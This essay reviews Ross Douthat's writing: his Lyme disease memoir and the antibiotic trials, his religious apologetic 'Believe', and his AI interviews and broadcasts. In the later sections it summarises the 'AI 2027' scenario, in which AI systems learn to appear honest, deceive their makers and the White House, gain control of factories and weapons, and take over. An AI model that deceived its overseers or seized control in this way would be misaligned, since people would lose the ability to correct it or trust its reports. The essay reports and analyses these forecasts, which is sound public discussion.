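"The Deep Places" is a memoir of the Lyme disease Douthat developed in 2015 and an argument about what patients can know when their doctors have run out of treatments. Ticks spread the bacterium that causes Lyme. A few weeks of antibiotics cure most people, but roughly one in ten still have fatigue, pain or trouble thinking months later. Most infectious-disease specialists call this post-treatment Lyme disease syndrome and doubt that a surviving infection causes it. A minority of doctors call it chronic Lyme, believe the bacteria are still there, and prescribe antibiotics for months or years.

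Douthat sides with the minority. He argues that the bacteria can survive a short course of drugs, as some experiments on animals suggest, and that the standard blood tests miss real cases because officials designed the criteria to count cases consistently. His larger claim is that a patient whom medicine cannot help may reasonably experiment by trying a treatment, watching how his body responds and keeping what works. Douthat did this for years with combinations of antibiotics. He eventually bought a Rife machine, a device based on a 1930s theory that the right frequencies kill microbes, and reported with some embarrassment that it seemed to help.

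Researchers have tested longer antibiotic treatment against a placebo in randomised trials. Mark Klempner and colleagues published the best-known results in 2001. They enrolled 129 people who still had symptoms after treatment for documented Lyme disease. The treated patients received the antibiotic ceftriaxone by drip for 30 days and then doxycycline pills for 60. The trial's monitors stopped it early because the drugs were very unlikely to show a benefit. Among patients who still had Lyme antibodies, 37 percent of those on antibiotics had improved after six months, compared with 40 percent of those on placebo. The researchers found no Lyme bacteria in more than 700 samples of blood and spinal fluid.

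Two smaller trials gave more support for antibiotic treatment. In 2003 Lauren Krupp and colleagues gave 28 days of ceftriaxone or a placebo to 55 people with severe fatigue. Six months later 64 percent of the treated group were clearly less tired, against 19 percent of the placebo group, but the drug had not made their thinking faster. More of the treated patients had guessed correctly what they were getting, which may explain part of the difference. Brian Fallon and colleagues (2008) tested ten weeks of treatment in 37 people with memory problems. The treated patients did better at week 12, but the advantage was gone by week 24.

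The largest trial came from the Netherlands in 2016. Anneleen Berende and colleagues gave 280 patients two weeks of ceftriaxone, then twelve weeks of either doxycycline, a two-drug combination or a placebo. The three groups ended up with almost the same scores for physical health.

Douthat replies that the trials are few, mostly small and mixed in their results, and that they tested fixed courses of one or two drugs, while the doctors he trusts vary the drugs and the length of treatment for each patient. He is partly right. Krupp's result on fatigue was large, and every patient in the Dutch trial had antibiotics at the start, so that trial could not test the effect of having none. But gaps in the trials are not evidence that longer treatment works. Experimenting on oneself is also unreliable. Two in five patients in Klempner's placebo group improved, and a person whose symptoms come and go,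 and who keeps trying new things, will sooner or later improve just after trying one of them. Douthat's experiments on himself led him to believe that both antibiotics and the Rife machine worked.

Douthat is more convincing on what a sick person should do. Someone who is badly ill and has no approved treatment can reasonably try a cheap and fairly safe one if nobody is running a trial of it. Months of intravenous antibiotics don't meet that standard. In 2017 the Centers for Disease Control described five patients who developed serious infections during treatment for chronic Lyme, some of whom died.

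### "Believe" (2025)

Douthat also gives great weight to personal testimony in "Believe: Why Everyone Should Be Religious". On the PBS programme Firing Line, he said he wrote it for people who are curious about religion but know nothing about it, and for educated people who would like it to be true but think that believing it would mean giving up reason. He wants to persuade both groups that it probably is true. He argues against materialism, the view that everything that exists, including the mind, is physical.

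He begins with the order of the universe. Physicists have found that some basic quantities, such as the strength of gravity, seem to lie within the narrow range that allows stars, chemistry and life. Douthat takes this "fine-tuning" as a sign that someone made the universe with us in mind. Materialists often answer that there may be countless universes with different settings, and that living things can only exist in one that suits them. Douthat thinks an infinity of invisible worlds is harder to believe in than God. Neither side can calculate how likely its explanation was to begin with, so the argument makes a creator a serious possibility without making one probable.

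Douthat's second step is consciousness. A complete account of which brain cells fire when someone sees red would not explain why seeing red feels like anything, and he says materialists have no explanation for that. He also argues that human minds supposedly evolved to survive on the savannah, yet can work out quantum mechanics, which suggests to him that they were made in the image of their creator. This argument is weaker than the one about seeing red, because natural selection can favour general abilities like counting and imagining, and people needed thousands of years, writing and many instruments to get from those to physics.

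Phil Zuckerman, a sociologist who debated Douthat at a California college, called the argument from consciousness "precarious". Pitzer College's *Zuckerman Spars with NYT Columnist on Faith and Secularism* reports that he asked whether God's existence should depend on what neuroscientists can't yet explain. Douthat can answer that more data about the brain may never explain consciousness. But even if materialism is false, God might not exist. The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of consciousness, rejected materialism but considered himself an atheist.

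The third step is religious experience. Douthat notes that people kept having visions, near-death experiences and encounters with spirits after their societies stopped expecting them to. In near-death experiences, Tibetans may see the Buddha and Catholics a saint, but both report the light and the tunnel. He concludes that there is probably a God, a soul and lesser spiritual powers. One of his reasons for joining an old religion rather than exploring alone is that some of these powers may be unfriendly, and the old religions have rules for dealing with them. They also supply discipline, and he compares the solitary seeker to someone who hopes to get good at a sport in the backyard without joining a team.

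Douthat explains why he is a Christian only at the end. He thinks God can be reached through many traditions, and that a beginner could reasonably start with the most accessible one. But he finds the life, death and resurrection of Jesus the most convincing revelation of God, and calls belief in it a "rational sequel" to the earlier steps. His case for Christianity is a separate argument about history, and a reader could accept everything before it and become a Muslim.

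### Cowen's questions

Cowen, who liked the book but isn't religious, pressed Douthat on these steps in their January 2025 conversation. He started with the simulation hypothesis, the idea that if advanced civilisations can run many simulated worlds, we may well be living in one. He asked how believing that differs from being religious. Douthat said the simulators would in effect be minor gods, and that anyone who took the idea seriously should ask what they want from us. Cowen then asked why the Christian God might not be a middle manager too, with higher gods above him. Douthat appealed to parsimony, saying we shouldn't add layers without evidence. Cowen found that odd from someone who accepts the Trinity and a host of spirits. Douthat replied that a theory has to account for the experiences people report, which may justify belief in spirits but can't establish whether anything stands above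 God.

Cowen also doubted that anyone should trust their own faith, because children tend to inherit their parents' religion, as Hindus and Buddhists do in Sri Lanka. Douthat said that people inherit politics too, and that Cowen's upbringing presumably shaped his economics, yet Cowen still argues for his views. People also convert, as Douthat's own family did. Douthat is right that the origin of a belief doesn't refute it, though economists who disagree can at least check their views against new data. But Cowen said he would rather be less certain about everything than more certain about religion, and Douthat had no real answer to that.

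Cowen thought it obvious that the chemistry of psychedelic drugs produces the visions. Douthat suggested that the brain normally limits what the mind can perceive, and that drugs, like a hermit's fasting, may relax that limit. Douthat's view is consistent, since knowing that a drug sets off an experience doesn't settle whether the experience is true. For the same reason, the visions are poor evidence for either side. They would be good evidence if people came back with information they could not otherwise have had.

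Douthat's weakest argument was that quantum mechanics requires a conscious observer to turn possibilities into facts. Cowen said a measuring device is enough, and Douthat answered that a ruler is only a piece of wood until somebody reads it. His answer fits the word "measurement", but in the laboratory a detector, or even stray air molecules, will destroy the quantum effect whether or not anyone is looking.

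Cowen finally asked why nobody has recorded an angel. Douthat mentioned Fatima in Portugal, where a large crowd reported strange movements of the sun in 1917, and said that spirits with wills of their own would not perform on demand. He admitted that the request was not completely unfair and asked for a few more decades. In 2020 he had told Cowen that he rejects Mormonism mainly because archaeologists have found no trace of the ancient American civilisations it describes. The test is sensible but favours religions whose claims nobody can check.

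### Pinker's case

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and an atheist, debated Douthat in February 2026 at Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church in Manhattan. The Free Press and CBS News staged the debate on the question "Do We Need God?" (The Free Press, *DEBATE*, 2026). Pinker said we do not. As quoted by Gript, an Irish news site, he argued that reason, which education and science can strengthen, gives people a common mission to "reduce suffering and enhance flourishing". He thinks people can have compassion and forgiveness without religion or its superstition and intolerance. He also pointed out that more religious countries and American states tend to be worse off.

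The moderator, Sarah Isgur, asked whether politics had become the new tribal religion. Pinker replied that if it had, the least religious people would be the most polarised. According to the Washington Examiner's *The independent nones* (2026), he said evangelical Christians are the most politically committed group and have the lowest opinion of the other side. When reminded that communists also claimed to follow reason, he said that people who clung to Marxism after its disasters were not being rational. Gript's columnist objected that a Christian could disown the crimes of Christians in the same way.

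The biologist Jerry Coyne, who admits his bias, wrote in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker vs. Douthat debate* (2026) that Pinker "wiped the floor with Douthat". He complained that Douthat called God's existence self-evident, left out most of his book's scientific arguments, and never answered the point about well-being. Douthat could have answered that poor and insecure people may turn to religion for help, in which case hardship explains the piety. Within the United States, a 2019 Pew study found that 36 percent of people active in a congregation called themselves very happy, against 25 percent of those with no religion. That doesn't show that religion makes people happy either, and neither set of figures bears on whether God exists, the subject of "Believe".

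## Artificial intelligence in his columns, interviews and broadcasts

Before 2023 Douthat usually wrote about technology as a disappointment or a distraction, and he rarely mentioned machines that think. An exception came in January 2018, at a live recording of Conversations with Tyler. While explaining how a larger child tax credit might raise the birth rate, he conceded that screens might do more to keep couples apart. In that case, he joked, the credit would still be there for "the Butlerian Jihad of the future". In Frank Herbert's "Dune" novels this is the war against thinking machines, after which trained humans do the work of computers. A man in the audience asked whether Douthat would lead one. He proposed keeping young children away from screens at home and in school until they had spent a good deal of time with the physical world and other people, and admitted that this programme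 was limited and boring.

Another question that evening was how AI would change religion. Douthat was very sceptical that faster computers would become conscious by accident. He thought a conscious machine would require a remarkable breakthrough, which would teach theologians something about the mind.

### The first AI columns and a novel

AI became a regular subject for Douthat after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In "The Return of the Magicians" (2023), he described the excitement about AI and the revived interest in psychedelic drugs and UFOs as signs that people wanted contact with minds other than their own. "Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?" followed in February 2024, after Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. It begins with an imagined 1950s science-fiction story about a computer that answers every question and turns out to have a hidden agenda.

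His April 2025 essay, *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive*, is broader. Douthat argues that the internet, the smartphone and now AI are forcing humanity through a "bottleneck", the biologists' term for a period of pressure that many populations do not survive. He expects customs, art forms and whole peoples to disappear unless somebody deliberately keeps them going. He cites college students who struggle to read anything longer than a phone screen as one early sign.

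This sounds different from "The Decadent Society", which described a rich country where little changes. Douthat has not withdrawn that thesis, and he does not need to, because he had named a great invention as one way out of decadence. An AI revolution could end the stagnation without showing that it never happened. But it would end only part of the stagnation, since faster technology does not by itself raise birth rates or make Congress work better, and the essay suggests that digital life is weakening families and culture.

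Douthat started a fantasy novel in his twenties, dropped it, and went back to it while ill with Lyme disease. He hoped to sell it to HBO, but by January 2025 he was serialising it free on Substack as "The Falcon's Children", and he told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that AI was one of the reasons. He did not fully believe that AI would ever write fiction as well as people do, but "on the off chance" that it would, he wanted his book out first. He also said that art with a human consciousness behind it is inherently better. Even if that is true, he had good reason to publish early, because large numbers of machine-written novels could make his much harder to find.

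In the same conversation he said that an extreme fear of AI is "effectively a theory of the Antichrist", because it predicts a single power that rules everyone. He counted it among theories of "things not in evidence to me in the year of our Lord 2025", though he sounded very different on television twenty months later.

### "Interesting Times"

Douthat told Cowen that he preferred reading to listening, but was trying to accept that the culture was becoming more oral. In April 2025 the Times gave him an interview podcast, "Interesting Times". It took over the feed of "Matter of Opinion", a round-table podcast on which he had argued with other Times columnists. Each week he normally interviewed one guest for about an hour, and the Times released the conversation as audio, video and an edited transcript.

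His time as host ended when he left for CBS in August 2026. In *Ross Douthat leaves. Jim Daly retires. An era is ending*, the Catholic commentator Wolfgang (2026) regretted the loss and doubted that Douthat could be as thorough on a programme with commercials. The AI interviews support Wolfgang's point, because much of their value is in the second and third follow-up questions.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

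Daniel Kokotajlo, the guest on 15 May 2025, had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In April 2025 he and his co-authors had published "AI 2027", a scenario of about 50 pages that describes the coming years month by month. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that each step was their best guess at what would happen next.

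He set out the sequence for Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Companies are training AI systems to complete tasks on their own, like remote employees. By early 2027 the systems are good enough to replace software engineers. This speeds up AI research, and soon the systems do all of that research too. They reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Within about a year they reach superintelligence, which means they are better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

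The danger comes from misalignment, a gap between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers intended. An AI's goals develop from whatever its training rewards, and programmers do not write them in line by line. Kokotajlo compared this to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve your problem but may care more about whatever determines his pay. In the scenario, a company rewards its AIs for impressive research and adds some training in honesty, but it can punish only the lies it catches, so the AIs learn to appear honest.

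In the third quarter of 2027 the company's researchers find signs of deception, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company chooses a quick fix that only hides the problem. The United States and China are racing each other, so their governments hand over more and more factories and weapons to AIs that seem obedient. Once the AIs have enough power to stop pretending, they kill everyone. In the other, the company takes the time to fix the problem properly, and people stay in charge of machines that make nearly all human work unnecessary.

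Douthat thought even the happy ending was hard to reconcile with representative democracy, since a few officials and AI experts would control everything. Kokotajlo said it might be worse, because by default the chief executive of the winning company would give the orders. But he did not think dictatorship was inevitable. He pointed out that the American army could also overpower everyone else in the country, yet it answers to elected politicians. He wanted Congress at least to be able to see what the AIs were doing and have a say in their goals.

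Douthat doubted the predicted speed of change more than the predicted outcome. He had written about zoning, and he knew that a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot plumber would still need land and supply chains that people control. He guessed that going from the design to large numbers of factories would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo thought this reasonable but too slow. He argued that a president who heard that China was about to pull ahead would create special zones without the usual rules. The United States had converted car factories to build bombers in a couple of years during the Second World War, and he thought superintelligent managers might do something similar in six months.

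The wartime example supports Douthat about as much as it supports Kokotajlo. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and did not reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944, even with the backing of a whole nation at war. Responding to the interview in *When the Music Stops*, Littlejohn called it quite implausible that computer code could overcome physical obstacles so easily. Kokotajlo gave a better reply later in the conversation. He said that if the AIs are deceiving the White House the whole time, it matters little whether the factories take one year or five, because nobody will know there is anything to stop.

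Douthat also doubted that governments would act in time, because people are bad at regulating against dangers they have not yet experienced. He said that anyone who wants limits on AI might therefore have to root for a mistake that kills people and frightens politicians, and admitted that this sounded sinister. Kokotajlo would not hope for a disaster, but he agreed about the politics and said this was what made the situation so frightening, since no one could learn from an AI takeover afterwards. He took some comfort from the fact that chatbots were already telling small lies, because this gave researchers a couple of years to work on the problem, although no government would pass a law over something as minor as a false link in a term paper.

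Douthat then asked about consciousness. He said AI researchers tell him it is irrelevant whether a machine is self-aware, but then talk as if it will be. He thought it might matter a great deal, because an AI that cannot examine its own thinking may keep making things up, while one that can is more likely to form ideas about its own destiny and decide that people are in the way. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, separated what a machine does from whether it feels anything. If consciousness means being able to reflect on how you might be wrong, he said, companies will produce it in training, because nobody can do difficult work without it. He thought most philosophers would say that such a machine probably has real experiences too, but he called the matter controversial.

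Douthat replied that Kokotajlo's answer relies on consciousness emerging from complicated systems, an idea he had doubted in 2018 and argues against in "Believe". Still, the answer is enough for the forecast, because the AIs in Kokotajlo's scenario only have to plan, hide things and correct their errors. Readers who are certain that machines will never feel anything have no less reason to worry about such AIs.

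Douthat had two last doubts. The first was whether skill would bring power, since an AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency does not thereby control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed completely, and said that he and his co-authors had asked how much real power each skill would bring. Douthat also thought that many people would go on preferring human workers. Fixing a toilet is hard for a robot, which may never do it much better than an ordinary plumber. He said he was stubborn and would keep hiring a human research assistant, even though the best AI models might already be better in some ways. Kokotajlo said only that this was hard to predict and that everyone would soon find out. He could have replied that a company often can't keep human workers out of preference once its competitors have cut their costs.

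At the end of the interview, Douthat asked what people would be for in a world that no longer needed their work. Kokotajlo hoped his children would be good and wise, because those qualities matter even to people without jobs. Douthat said he had a religious answer, but offered the example of "Star Trek", in which people have ended scarcity and explore space. Kokotajlo liked the idea of going into space but said the AIs would do the planning, and humans who tried to help would only mess things up. Douthat ended by promising to see him on the front lines of the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in the "Dune" novels.

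In a Times newsletter the next day, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025), Douthat said that he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska but gave three reasons for taking the forecast seriously:

- AI had kept improving faster than many observers expected, and bold predictions, including one that Kokotajlo made in 2021, had generally been better guides than cautious ones.
- Even slower progress would bring milder forms of the same troubles, as AI took over people's work and imitated their personalities, and some system might still run amok and cause a disaster.
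- Many of the people running the AI companies believe in futures this extreme, and that matters even if they are deluded.

The second reason is the most useful because it doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's dates. The third is a reason for a journalist to cover the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to come true.

Kokotajlo had already told Douthat that he now leaned towards 2028, and *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he said AGI could arrive by 2029. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, close to the scenario's schedule, but people still directed the research and no system was superintelligent.

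### Peter Thiel and Dario Amodei

Six weeks after the Kokotajlo interview, Douthat talked to Peter Thiel, the investor whose ideas about stagnation he had used in "The Decadent Society". Thiel still thought technology had stagnated, except for AI. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Woodhouse summarises him as saying that the people and forces holding back technological progress are the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. Thiel particularly fears a world government that takes power by promising to protect everyone from nuclear war, runaway AI and similar dangers.

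Douthat asked how such a government would get its power. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, and Douthat suggested that an Antichrist might ban all further progress but be very pleased with what Palantir had already built. Thiel said he did not think that was what he was doing. Douthat had identified a difficulty in Thiel's position, because nobody could stop research worldwide without a great deal of surveillance.

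Douthat also asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked again, Thiel said yes and added that he also wanted radical change. Douthat asked because he had the impression that some people in AI think it "speciesist" to care too much about human survival. He had said so to Kokotajlo, who confirmed that such people exist.

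He put the same concern to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the 12 February 2026 episode of the New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*. Douthat opens by asking whether the lords of AI are "on the side of the human race". The topics include the benefits of AI, white-collar job losses, robots and the chance that an AI might go rogue. Amodei worried that the economy would change within a few years, before people could adapt. He had argued in a January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that a machine takeover is not inevitable but is a real risk, because developers cannot fully predict what their training will produce.

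Anthropic addresses that risk mainly through Claude's constitution, a long document that explains how its AI model, Claude, should behave and why. Amodei told Douthat that the company relies mostly on principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic had also reported that one of its models, when asked, put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20 percent. Douthat then asked whether Amodei would believe a model that put the figure at 72 percent. Amodei replied that Anthropic does not know whether its models are conscious, or even quite what that would mean, but is open to the possibility.

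Douthat was right to press Amodei on whether Claude is conscious, although no number from the model could settle the question. Claude's descriptions of inner life derive from human writing and then from Anthropic's training, so it might give a figure of 72 percent whether or not it felt anything. Douthat's criticism of AI researchers in the Kokotajlo interview does not really apply to Amodei, who neither denied nor assumed that the machines were conscious.

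They finished with the Richard Brautigan poem that gave Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" its title. In the poem, people return to nature while machines watch over them. Douthat thought this sounded like a dystopia, and Amodei didn't really disagree. In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, the episode's transcript, Amodei wonders whether the distance between the good ending and some of the subtle bad ones is "relatively small", like the difference between eating and not eating a particular fruit in a garden.

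### A "narrow window"

Douthat was speaking with more urgency by his first commentary on "60 Minutes", on 13 September 2026. In the closing segment, "The Last Minute", he said that no story loomed larger than AI, as Gilmour (2026) reported in *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut*. He described what AI could now do in mathematics and mentioned a researcher who had warned that it might wipe out humanity. He said viewers did not have to believe that prophecy, but they should believe that "we may have a narrow window, this year, not the next ten" to make AI safe, a passage quoted in AV Club's *Ross Douthat gets the Andy Rooney spot in first episode* (2026).

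The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing ‘60 Minutes’ Hire Debuts With Startling TV Message* identifies the researcher only as a former Anthropic employee. The description fits Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had resigned five days earlier. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* that other current and former employees joined in. One was Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic. According to The New Indian Express's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), he put the risk that AI kills everyone over the next decade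 at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superhuman AI obedient. He considered the risk from current models low.

Neither man set a deadline of one year. Douthat's "this year" also differs greatly from what he said in January 2025, when he saw no evidence for such fears, and that May, when he expected land and supply chains to slow everything down. But he may not have contradicted himself. In 2025 he was estimating how long it would take to fill the world with robots, and in 2026 he was talking about how long people have to make AI safe, which could be much shorter. Kokotajlo had made this point to him, saying that slow factories are no help if the AIs in charge of them are already lying.

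But if governments regulate only after a disaster, as he believes, a one-year window will probably close before they act. President Donald Trump gave him little reason to expect faster action, saying in Ireland on the day of the broadcast that people were "bringing up things that won't happen".

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, had already given a more considered sceptical answer in June. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he argues that AI leaders mislead the public when they warn of catastrophe from their own products, and that they should stop. This is a fair suspicion about executives, since warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound very powerful. It is less convincing about Coxon, who was leaving the industry and said that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Coxon knows how companies train these models, but he could still be wrong about when one of them will become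 uncontrollable, and Douthat was right to tell viewers that they did not have to believe Coxon.

"60 Minutes" returned to AI on 4 October with *Will AI take your job?* (2026), about Americans who teach AI systems the skills they built over their careers. Another correspondent, Jon Wertheim, appears to have reported it. Douthat's main pieces that autumn were on other subjects.
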